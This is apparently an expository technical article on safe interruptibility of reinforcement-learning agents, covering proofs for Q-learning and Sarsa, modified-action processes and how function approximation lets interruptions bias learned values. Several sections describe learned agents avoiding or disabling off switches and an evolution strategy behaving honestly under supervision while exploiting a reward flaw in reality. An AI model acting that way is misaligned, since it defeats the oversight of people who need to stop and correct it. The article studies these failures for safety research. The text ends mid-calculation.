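# Safe Interruptibility of Neural-Network Learners: How Interruptions Affect Training and How Experience Replay Might Correct It

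## What it means for a learner to be safely interruptible

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A person supervising the agent may have to interrupt it while it learns, for example to stop a robot before it damages itself or its surroundings. A learning method is safely interruptible if these interruptions do not change the behaviour the agent finally learns.

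*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, the operator shuts it down and brings it back in, and the robot earns no reward. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside.

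Nobody intended this, since the rewards were right for the task and the operator only meant to keep the robot dry. The operator wants the robot to keep going out and let the operator deal with the rain. According to Orseau and Armstrong, the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, whereas people regard them as external to it. The same error could teach an agent to disable its off switch, or to provoke interruptions if they increased its reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) therefore ask for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

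Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns when nobody interrupts that agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Adam often takes over to brake, but never when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car then does best by following too closely, despite a small penalty, because this keeps Adam from braking. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that agents should learn how their environment works without learning the pattern of the interruptions.

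### States, rewards and Q-values

At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. If the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier, the task is a Markov decision process. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

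r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted future reward to expect from taking action a in state s. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step it changes one estimate:

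Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate, α, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target in square brackets. Suppose the warehouse robot is outside and its estimate for "carry box" is 5. It carries a box in and receives a reward of 1. It is now inside, where its best action has an estimated value of 6. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 5 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 5.14.

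The 6 in this calculation is an estimate. Using the current estimate of the next state's value in the learning target is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end. When the task actually ends, there is no next value to add, so the target is just r.

An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best might never discover a better one. Q-learning agents therefore usually explore by acting at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise take the action they estimate to be best.

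### Which policy the agent learns about, and where it keeps the values

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of a policy other than the behaviour policy, the one the agent follows while it gathers data. Its target uses the Q-value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa is on-policy and uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next. If an operator forced the robot to take a next action with a Q-value of 2 instead of 6, Sarsa's target would fall to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while Q-learning's would stay at 6.4.

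How Sarsa and Q-learning react to interruption depends on which next action enters the learning target. Leike and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the division between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which is not quite right. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed a version of Sarsa that draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, even when somebody has overruled that policy. This version is still on-policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

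The learners described so far are tabular. They store a separate Q-value for every state and action in a table, so updating one value leaves the others unchanged. Tables become impractical when there are very many possible states, as with camera images. The alternative is function approximation, in which a neural network computes all the Q-values from one shared set of parameters, so a single update changes the values of many states. Sharing parameters allows the network to estimate values for states it has never encountered, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it can also cause the learner to confuse or misidentify states.

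Deep Q-networks (DQN) combine Q-learning with a neural network and experience replay. The agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a buffer and trains on samples drawn from it, including transitions from earlier policies. The buffer's contents determine the state distribution, which is the share of the training data that comes from each state. Interruptions can change this distribution by changing what the buffer contains.

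### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three components.

- The initiation function I says whether the present situation calls for an interruption. It might respond to a signal from the operator's remote control, or to a sensor that detects the edge of a cliff. El Mhamdi and colleagues simplify it to a button, with I = 1 when somebody has pushed it and I = 0 otherwise.
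- The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent obeys when I = 1. It may change over time.
- The interruption policy, written πᴵᴺᵀ, is what the agent does when it obeys, such as backing away from the cliff or stopping all motion.

Together they turn any ordinary policy π into an interruptible one. In a Markov decision process, the probability that the interruptible policy takes action a in state s is

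INTθ(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

If the robot's own policy is always to carry the box and the interruption policy is always to return empty-handed, then with the button down and θ = 0.9, the robot returns empty-handed with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. With θ = 0, the robot always follows its own policy, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy.

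Orseau and Armstrong state that θ is the chance that the agent responds once a person has pressed the button, not the chance of the press itself, and that it belongs to the agent rather than the environment. The agent must sometimes ignore the button because, if it obeyed every time in some state, it would never try its other actions there and could not learn what they are worth. The scheme requires θ to rise towards 1 as training goes on.

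### Override and truncation

In the warehouse story, the rain shutdown changes what happens to a robot that goes outside. In the formal scheme, an override instead replaces the agent's chosen action with another for a time, and the episode continues. The learning algorithm treats the replacement action as if the agent had chosen it.

Truncation happens when something outside the task ends an episode before the task is over. The usual cause is a time limit, but an operator who switches the robot off and resets it also truncates the episode. In its documentation for the widely used Gymnasium software, the Farama Foundation distinguishes truncation from termination, in which the agent reaches a final state of the task, such as success or a fall (*Handling Time Limits*). After termination the target is the reward alone, but after truncation the learner should still bootstrap from the last state,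 because more reward would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) recommends bootstrapping when time limits exist only in training, and more generally whenever the environment did not cause the episode to end.

In the worked update, the result depends heavily on how the step is recorded. The robot is outside, its estimate for "carry box" is 5, and the best value inside is 6.

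| What happens and what the learner records | Target for "carry box" | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 5.14 |
| Override to "return empty-handed"; record shows the executed action | none | 5 |
| Same override; record shows the chosen action, "carry box" | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 5.04 |
| Truncation just after carrying; learner bootstraps | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 5.14 |
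| Same truncation; learner treats it as a termination | 1 | 4.6 |

An override leaves the estimate for carrying unchanged only if the record shows the action that was executed. If it shows the chosen action, the estimate mixes rainy and dry days, which is the same problem as in the warehouse. With the other values held fixed, the estimate then drifts towards 5.9, midway between 5.4 and 6.4, when it should reach 6.4. Langlois and Everitt point out more generally that a designer who can choose whether an intervention counts as a changed action or as a changed transition between states can choose whether Q-learning ignores it or adapts to it.

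Mistakes with truncation used to be common. Older versions of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gave a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation. The Farama Foundation checked the top four DQN tutorials in July 2022 and found that only one handled the difference correctly, according to its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains why the interface now gives two signals.

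Some interruptions fit neither description neatly. In the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues, the agent's path to its goal crosses a cell where, half the time, the environment holds it in place until the episode ends and gives it a reward of −1 per step. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues contrast this kind of interruption with Orseau and Armstrong's override, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

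### What the property requires

The 2016 definition requires that an agent, even after a number of interruptions, comes to act as if it would never be interrupted again. At each point in the history that the interrupted agent has actually produced, the formal version compares the reward its base policy would collect from there without further interruption with the reward the optimal policy would collect. The shortfall must vanish in the limit, though a weaker version requires this only of the average shortfall. The condition must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some suitable sequence of θ that rises to 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that tabular Q-learning satisfies the definition under stated conditions on exploration and learning rates.

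Safe interruptibility, by design, gives up some reward during training in exchange for a policy that fits the task as the designers specified it. The definition does not require the agent to maximize its reward under continued interruptions. If it did, the robot that stays indoors would be right, since 0.6 is more than 0.5.

With several agents, there may be no single optimal policy to compare against, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, which does not refer to optimality. It requires unlimited exploration and that the outcome of each update not depend on the interruption probability.

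### What the property does not cover

El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the difficulty is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid its off switch, since installing the switch is no technical challenge. They therefore call it misleading that press reports in 2016 described the work as a "big red button" against dangerous AI. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility*, a short wiki entry, that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. If an agent can foresee a shutdown before it has ever experienced one, and sees that it must keep running to reach its goal, it has a reason to resist. Adjusting past updates does not remove that reason. If the agent also knew about the code that makes it interruptible, it would have no reason to preserve that code.

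The entry wrongly describes the 2016 method as updating the agent as if it had received its expected reward, but the objection does not depend on this error. Orseau and Armstrong offer a partial reply. They prove a weak form of safe interruptibility for an idealised, uncomputable agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, and present this as a counter-example to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. However, that agent plans as though its choices will always take effect. Yudkowsky is concerned with an agent that takes the override mechanism into account when planning, and the theorem gives no assurance about such an agent.

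Orseau and Armstrong set aside scheduled interruptions, such as one hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should take these into account so that it leaves its work in good order, and they think this may need a completely different solution. Indifference also has a drawback, because an agent that ignores changes to its actions will, as Langlois and Everitt note, ignore them even when they result from damage it has done to itself.

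Safe interruptibility also does not cover how interruptions affect a finished policy in use. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that avoids traffic with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Temporary overrides degraded the task information in that memory and raised the risk of collision after the network regained control. Their best redesign, which gives the network information about the interruption, cut such collisions by 74% compared with the standard recurrent policy. The fault is in the network's memory during a flight, so even a policy learned without any bias from interruptions could have it.

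The term has since broadened in meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) applies "interruptible" to web agents whose users revise a request partway through.

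### From the table to the network

The theorems that El Mhamdi and colleagues presented in 2017 concern agents that keep their Q-values in a lookup table. In the paper's closing remarks, they name neural networks as a natural next subject of study. One of them, Alexandre Maurer, made a broader claim in a news item their university, EPFL, published at the time, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, saying that safe interruptibility can work "no matter how complicated the AI system is".

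The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common pitfall to assume that tabular convergence carries over to networks. In a table, the Q-learning update is on average a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this may not hold when a parametrised function replaces the table. The combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which researchers call the deadly triad, can make the values diverge. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) observes that many algorithms, including DQN, combine all three successfully.

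El Mhamdi and colleagues worried that a network could train stably and still not be safely interruptible, because interruptions push agents towards particular states and the network may overfit to them. They thought a suitable form of experience replay would probably solve the problem, but they did not test one, and they left open whether safe interruptibility still holds when a network replaces the table.

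## Why Q-learning with a table is unaffected by interruptions

The simplest way to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns is to finish training before adding the interruption mechanism. A designer could do this because Orseau and Armstrong prove that the optimal policy is safely interruptible. The harder case is an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it, but they prove that tabular Q-learning still learns the optimal policy. In the note *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Armstrong (2016) calls interruptibility "safe policy change" and corrigibility "safe value change". So the proof covers people replacing an agent's actions, but not rewriting its rewards.

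### The proof for Q-learning

If the operator overrides the warehouse robot and makes it return empty-handed, this changes how often the robot tries each action. But in a Markov decision process, an action has the same consequences with the same probabilities whoever chose it.

The argument holds only if the learner records the executed action. Leike and colleagues had to change their version of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, to record it.

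The other half of the argument concerns the learning target, which uses the best next action even if the operator overrides that action too. Given the current table, the average target for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states. The expression contains none of the three parts of the interruption scheme (I, θ and πᴵᴺᵀ), so the average target is the same with and without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong print this expression without γ, which must be a slip, because their update rule includes it.

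Only one table, Q*, has every entry equal to its own average target. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value in Q* acts optimally in the task without interruptions. Q-learning approaches Q* because the average targets are closer to Q* than the table used to compute them. If the worst entry in the table is wrong by 10 and γ = 0.9, no average target is wrong by more than 9. Once every entry has moved close to its average target, the worst error is about 9, and the next average targets are wrong by at most about 8.1. The error keeps shrinking in this way towards zero.

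The proof makes the standard assumptions that the task has finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state from every other, and that rewards are bounded. For each entry, the learning rates must also add up to infinity, so that the estimate can recover from any starting value, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random variation averages out. A rate of 1/n at the entry's nth update meets both conditions, but a fixed rate such as 0.1 fails the second, so the estimate keeps fluctuating when outcomes are random.

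Orseau and Armstrong also assume, to keep the proofs simple, that interruptions depend only on the current state. They note that most of their results hold without this assumption, because an interruption that depends on the past still changes the policy, not the environment. So an operator who overrides the robot at every tenth step would not bias its table, provided the robot keeps exploring. Treating truncation as termination, however, can bias even a tabular learner's estimates.

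### The step that needs a table

Interruptions change how often the agent visits each state. If the operator keeps sending the robot indoors, 900 of its next 1,000 updates might concern indoor states and only 100 outdoor ones. The proof still holds because each table entry has its own estimate and learning rate. With a rate of 1/n, an entry is the average of all the targets it has received. The outdoor entries take longer to become accurate, but the extra indoor updates do not pull them towards a different value.

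Langlois and Everitt make this step explicit in their general convergence theorem by writing the update as if it applied to the whole table at once, with a learning rate of zero for every entry that the agent did not just visit. The agent's route through the environment then affects the update only through the learning rates. As long as the rates for each entry satisfy the two conditions on their sums, the route affects how fast the table converges but not the values it converges to.

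In a neural network, where states share parameters, the frequency of visits can affect the values themselves as well as the speed of learning.

### How much exploration is enough

The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, but the exploration rate ε must also fall to zero for its own policy to become optimal, and θ must rise to 1 for it to become fully obedient. If both happen too quickly, the agent may stop trying some of its actions.

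Orseau and Armstrong show that the following schedule is slow enough, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

Suppose c = c′ = 1 and, in the worst case, the operator presses the button at every visit. At the 10,000th visit, the agent explores with probability ε = 1/100 and ignores the button with probability 1 − θ = 1/100. The chance that it explores without interruption is therefore 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If four actions are available, the chance that it explores a particular one without interruption is 1 in 40,000.

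The agent still explores enough because its chances of uninterrupted exploration add up to infinity. The chance at the nth visit is 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The expected number of uninterrupted explorations is about 9.8 over the first 10,000 visits and about 14.4 over the first million, and each further tenfold increase in visits adds about 2.3. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent will try each action infinitely often with probability 1.

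A slightly faster schedule would break the guarantee. If ε and 1 − θ both fell as 1/n, the chance of an uninterrupted exploration at the nth visit would be 1/n², and the expected number over the whole of training would be only about 1.6. The schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues print for m agents uses the mth root of n, which reduces to this faster schedule for a single agent, so the square-root schedule is the one to rely on. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) also notes that the method works only with a slow enough schedule, but it wrongly places θ in the Q-learning equation, when θ affects only which action the agent takes.

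The guarantee requires the agent to ignore some interruptions. Under the square-root schedule, the agent has a 10% chance of ignoring an interruption on its 100th visit to a state, which matters if the state is the edge of a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a second schedule, with ε = c/log(t) and θ = 1 − c′/log(t), is also sufficient. It depends on the total number of steps t rather than on visits to each state. With c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about 11% of interruptions at step 10,000. Armstrong lists an even slower schedule for some agents, 1 − 1/log(log(t)), under which they would ignore about 45% at the same step.

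El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such schedules are designed to handle an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster schedules may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how good the policy will be after any finite amount of training. With four actions and an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, a million visits to a state yield on average fewer than four uninterrupted explorations of each action.

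### A task in which the best interruptible policy avoids interruption

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state task to show why it is not safe to have the agent earn as much reward as it can while people interrupt it. The agent starts in state 1, and the discount factor is 0.5.

- In state 1, action a pays 1 and leads to state 2, while action b pays 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1.
- In state 2, action a pays 1 and leads back to state 1, while action b pays nothing. Interruptions happen only here, and they force the agent to take b.

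Without interruptions, the agent should always choose a. It then earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Now suppose that θ is at least 0.5. An agent that follows the same policy still earns 1 on its first step, but on the second, in state 2, it earns 1 only if nobody interrupts it. Even if it earned 1 at every later step, its return could not exceed

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

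Later interruptions reduce this further, so the true value is below 1.75. If the agent stays in state 1 and always takes b, it earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The best policy under interruption is therefore to avoid state 2, where interruptions happen.

This policy falls 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum of 2 at every step. The gap never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weaker version of safe interruptibility, which depends only on the average shortfall.

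Q-learning does not have this problem. In state 1, its estimates converge to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b, so under its own policy the agent still enters state 2, no matter how often the operator interrupts it there.

### Why Sarsa fails, and the repair

Sarsa learns to avoid state 2, because the next action in its target is increasingly the forced one there. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa's average target converges to

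r(s, a) + γ E[ θ I(s′) Qᴵᴺᵀ(s′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max Q(s′, a′) ]

where Qᴵᴺᵀ(s′) is the average Q-value of the actions the interruption policy would take in the next state. As θ approaches 1, the forced action replaces the best one wherever I = 1.

In the two-state task, suppose Sarsa has learned to choose b in state 1, where b is worth 1.8. State 2 is then worth at most 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, because the forced action gives no reward. Action a in state 1 is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, so Sarsa continues to favor b. Its estimates are correct only for an agent that people will keep interrupting.

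The repair changes only the next action in the target, which now comes from the agent's own policy even when the operator has overruled that policy. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa. Because θ no longer enters the target and exploration fades over time, Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning under the same conditions.

### Dynamic safe interruptibility and neutral learning rules

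Continued exploration and updates unaffected by interruption, on which the Q-learning proof rests, are also the two conditions of dynamic safe interruptibility. In the exact definition of El Mhamdi and colleagues, the following must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

1. There is a sequence of θ that rises to 1 under which the agents still take every action in every state infinitely often.
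2. Given the current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible result of the update does not depend on θ.

For a single agent, the second condition is

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" calls a learning rule neutral if its formula does not use θ, which controls how likely interruptions are, and if each recorded experience is independent of θ given the state, the action and the Q-values. Q-learning is neutral because it records only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Sarsa is not, because it also records the next action, which may be the result of an interruption. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, is neutral. A single agent with a neutral rule and a suitable exploration schedule has dynamic safe interruptibility, but neutrality is not enough for several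 agents that learn independently of one another.

The 2017 definition is weaker than the 2016 one. The second condition covers only what happens in an update once the state and action are fixed, not how often each state and action comes up. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can cause some entries to be updated more often than others, and that this may favour one equilibrium when learning could settle at several. A single tabular Q-learner can converge only to Q*, so the imbalance does no lasting harm.

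### Which learners adapt when their actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to a much wider range of interventions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the usual model, which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The interruption scheme is a special case. The function can also represent a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. The model distinguishes the virtual policy, which the agent specifies, from the empirical policy, which describes the actions actually executed.

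In an ordinary Markov decision process, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that they are no longer equivalent when something modifies the agent's actions, and that a learner's response to the modification depends on which definition it satisfies in the limit.

- Q-learning satisfies an equation in which P_A does not appear. It converges to the optimal policy for the unmodified task if it visits every state and action infinitely often.
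- Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa. P_A is again absent from its equation, and the limit is the same.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed. It accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one, so it may steer towards states where interference is less likely, yet it has no incentive to disguise its policy.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. They take every effect of P_A into account, and may both steer away from interference and shape the policy to deceive a supervisor.

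Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to modifications. Virtual Sarsa ignores them, Empirical Sarsa partly adapts to them and evolution strategies adapt fully, although all three are on-policy. The result for evolution strategies is also relevant to whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible, a question Orseau and Armstrong left open. At least in their plain form, these methods optimise for the interruptions as well as the task.

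Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in an environment they call Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and with probability 0.1 it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

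They also used modified versions of two environments from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch environment, they count being held in place as a changed action. In the other, an agent heading for gold can drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions are random. They shrank this grid and biased the random actions away from the gold to make learning easier.

| Learner | Simulation-Oversight: choice | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
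|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | Yes | No |

In Simulation-Oversight, each learner ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa attempted the exploit in reality, and the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing simulation. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation so that it could exploit the flaw in reality. This policy earned the most reward but took far more training data to find. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the fault in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

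The other two environments show why ignoring modifications can be a problem. The learners either left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, or avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. With Q-learning, a designer can get the right behaviour in both environments by recording the effect of the whisky as part of the environment. This works only if the modification depends on the policy only through its action probabilities in the current state. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight does not meet this condition, because what happens in reality depends on what the policy would do in simulation.

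Langlois and Everitt report the same behaviour in every run in these two environments, but they give the number of runs per learner as 10 in one place and 15 in another, and the length of training as both 10 million and 100 million steps. In the off-switch environment, they used a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which does not satisfy the convergence conditions, and some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies.

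A further experiment used a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a modification that favours the actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and received an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action, and so averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities directly, split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt did not explain its behaviour, which differed from that of all the other learners.

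Their theorems also have limits. A modification can block an action permanently, so random exploration no longer ensures that the agent tries every action. Empirical Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. In one example, an action has the highest value as long as the policy takes it with probability below 1. Once the policy always takes it, the modification takes effect and the action's value falls to −0.8, below another action's value of 2.

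Conrad and colleagues have since extended the model to agents that observe only part of the state and to overrides that can depend on the whole history of the interaction. The 2021 convergence proofs apply only to tables in which the agent can look up its exact state, so they do not cover this extension. Langlois and Everitt also used such tables in their experiments. They identified each state by a single number and gave every learner a separate value for each state and action, so no learner had to share parameters between states.

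## How interruptions change what a network learns by changing which states it sees

Training adjusts a neural network's shared parameters to reduce the average error over the data. In that average, a state that supplies 40% of the data counts four times as much as one that supplies 10%. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each state, and therefore how much each state counts. The network may then learn different values even though every recorded transition is correct.

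El Mhamdi and colleagues raise this worry when they remark that a network may "overfit" the states to which interruptions push the agent. In its simplest form, however, the problem does not go away with more data. It therefore differs from overfitting in the usual sense, where a model fits chance patterns in a limited data set and more data would help.

### Two states that look the same

Suppose a robot serves two loading bays, x and y, which look identical to its camera. In each bay, it can take action a or b. Action a gives a reward of 1 in x and 0 in y, while b gives 0.6 in both. The robot's actions don't affect later rewards, so the discount factor can be 0. The robot tries both actions equally often.

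The network receives the same image in both bays, so it has to give action a a single value, v. This is a case of state aliasing, which means treating two situations as the same state although they differ in something that matters. If a share p of the data comes from x, the average squared error for action a is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)(0 − v)²

and this is smallest when v = p.

Without interruptions, 700 of every 1,000 visits are to bay x. The network values a at 0.7 and b at 0.6, so the robot chooses a. Then an operator starts diverting the robot from bay x when people are working there, so the robot misses 500 of those 700 visits. The remaining data are 200 visits to x and 300 to y, so p is now 0.4. The network now values a at 0.4, and the robot switches to b.

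| Learner | Share of data from x | Value of a in x | Value of a in y | Choice in x | Choice in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with separate entries | 70% or 40% | 1 | 0 | a | b |
| Network that sees one image | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | a | a |
| Network that sees one image | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | b | b |

Once the interruptions stop, the robot visits x 70% of the time again. It chooses b and earns 0.6 per visit, although a would earn it 0.7 on average. Even without interruptions, this robot could not satisfy the 2016 definition of safe interruptibility, which compares it with the optimal policy, because a robot that could tell the bays apart would earn 0.88. But the interruptions reduce its average reward by a further 0.1, and longer training under the same interruptions would not reverse that loss.

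The learning rule still meets the second condition of dynamic safe interruptibility, because each update for action a moves v towards 1 in bay x and towards 0 in bay y, whether or not anyone interrupts the robot. Interruptions change only how often each kind of update occurs, and v settles where the two balance. An update rule that doesn't depend on interruptions is therefore not enough to stop them from affecting what a network learns.

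A change in the values does not always change the policy. Here the robot keeps choosing action a as long as x supplies more than 60% of the data. But in a longer task, a change in policy can shift the data again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this loop, in which the policy determines the data, the data determine the learning targets used to update the network, and the updated network changes the policy.

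### The state distribution in linear value estimation

The same dependence appears when the learner bootstraps, and it has an exact formula for a linear approximator. A linear approximator describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. It is much simpler than a neural network, although the last layer of a typical DQN works this way.

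Suppose the learner is estimating the values of a fixed policy. Let

- Φ be the matrix of features, with one row for each state,
- w be the vector of weights, so that the estimated values are Φw,
- P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy,
- r be the vector of expected rewards, and
- D be the diagonal matrix that holds each state's share of the data.

After a step from s to s′ with reward R, the learner changes its weights by

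α [ R + γφ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw ] φ(s)

The square brackets contain the learning target minus the present estimate. Averaged over the states in proportion to their share of the data, the change is

α Φᵀ D (r + γPΦw − Φw)

Learning can settle only where this average is zero, which means that

Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ w = Φᵀ D r

where I is now the identity matrix, not the initiation function. If the matrix that multiplies w has an inverse, the solution is

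w = (Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ)⁻¹ Φᵀ D r

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) proves convergence using a more general form of the average update. D appears twice in the solution and does not generally cancel, so interruptions that change D also change w.

A table corresponds to giving each state a feature of its own, so that Φ = I. The solution becomes

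w = (D(I − γP))⁻¹ D r = (I − γP)⁻¹ D⁻¹ D r = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

These are the true values of the policy, and they do not depend on D. Cancelling D uses D⁻¹, which exists only if every state appears in the data.

The loading bays show how much bootstrapping can add to the bias. Suppose γ is 0.9, the policy always chooses a, and the next bay after action a is x 70% of the time. The true values are 7.3 for x and 6.3 for y, and a learner with separate features learns them regardless of how much of the data comes from each bay. With one feature common to both bays, the solution is w = p/(1 − 0.9) = 10p, where p is the share of the data that comes from x. The learner estimates 7 when x supplies 70% of the data and 4 when it supplies 40%. The average reward in the data falls by only 0.3, but the estimated value falls by 3 because the learner uses its biased estimate to compute its targets.

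Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also bounded the error of linear estimation when the data come from following the policy itself. For the update above, the error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with the given features, or ten times when γ = 0.9. They weight each state's squared error by the share of time the policy spends there, so the overall error can be small even when the estimate for a rarely visited state is far off. For example, if the weighted root-mean-square error is 0.1, the estimate for a state with 1% of the visits could be wrong by as much as 1.

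### When learning moves away from the right values

The formula for w gives the point where learning can settle, but learning may never reach it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that learning converges when the data follow the policy's steady-state distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. They state that for any other sampling distribution, some task and set of features will make the values diverge. Baird had published a counterexample with similar implications in 1995.

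*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* explains their example, which has two states. The first state leads to the second, and we assume for simplicity that the second leads back to itself. Their features are 1 and 2, so a single weight w gives them the values w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so w = 0 gives exactly the right values, and the formula gives w = 0 for every D with which it has a solution.

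An update in the first state changes w in proportion to 2γw − w, which is 0.8w when γ = 0.9. The update moves the first state's value towards the second's, but it also raises the second state's value by twice as much, so the gap widens. An update in the second state changes w in proportion to 2 × (2γw − 2w), or −0.4w, which moves w back towards 0. Without interruptions, the policy spends almost all its time in the second state, so w shrinks to 0.

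Now suppose an operator overrides the agent in the second state with probability q at each step and returns it to the first. If the learner trains only on the steps that its own policy took, a share q of its data comes from the first state. The average change in w is then proportional to

0.8q − 0.4(1 − q) = 1.2q − 0.4

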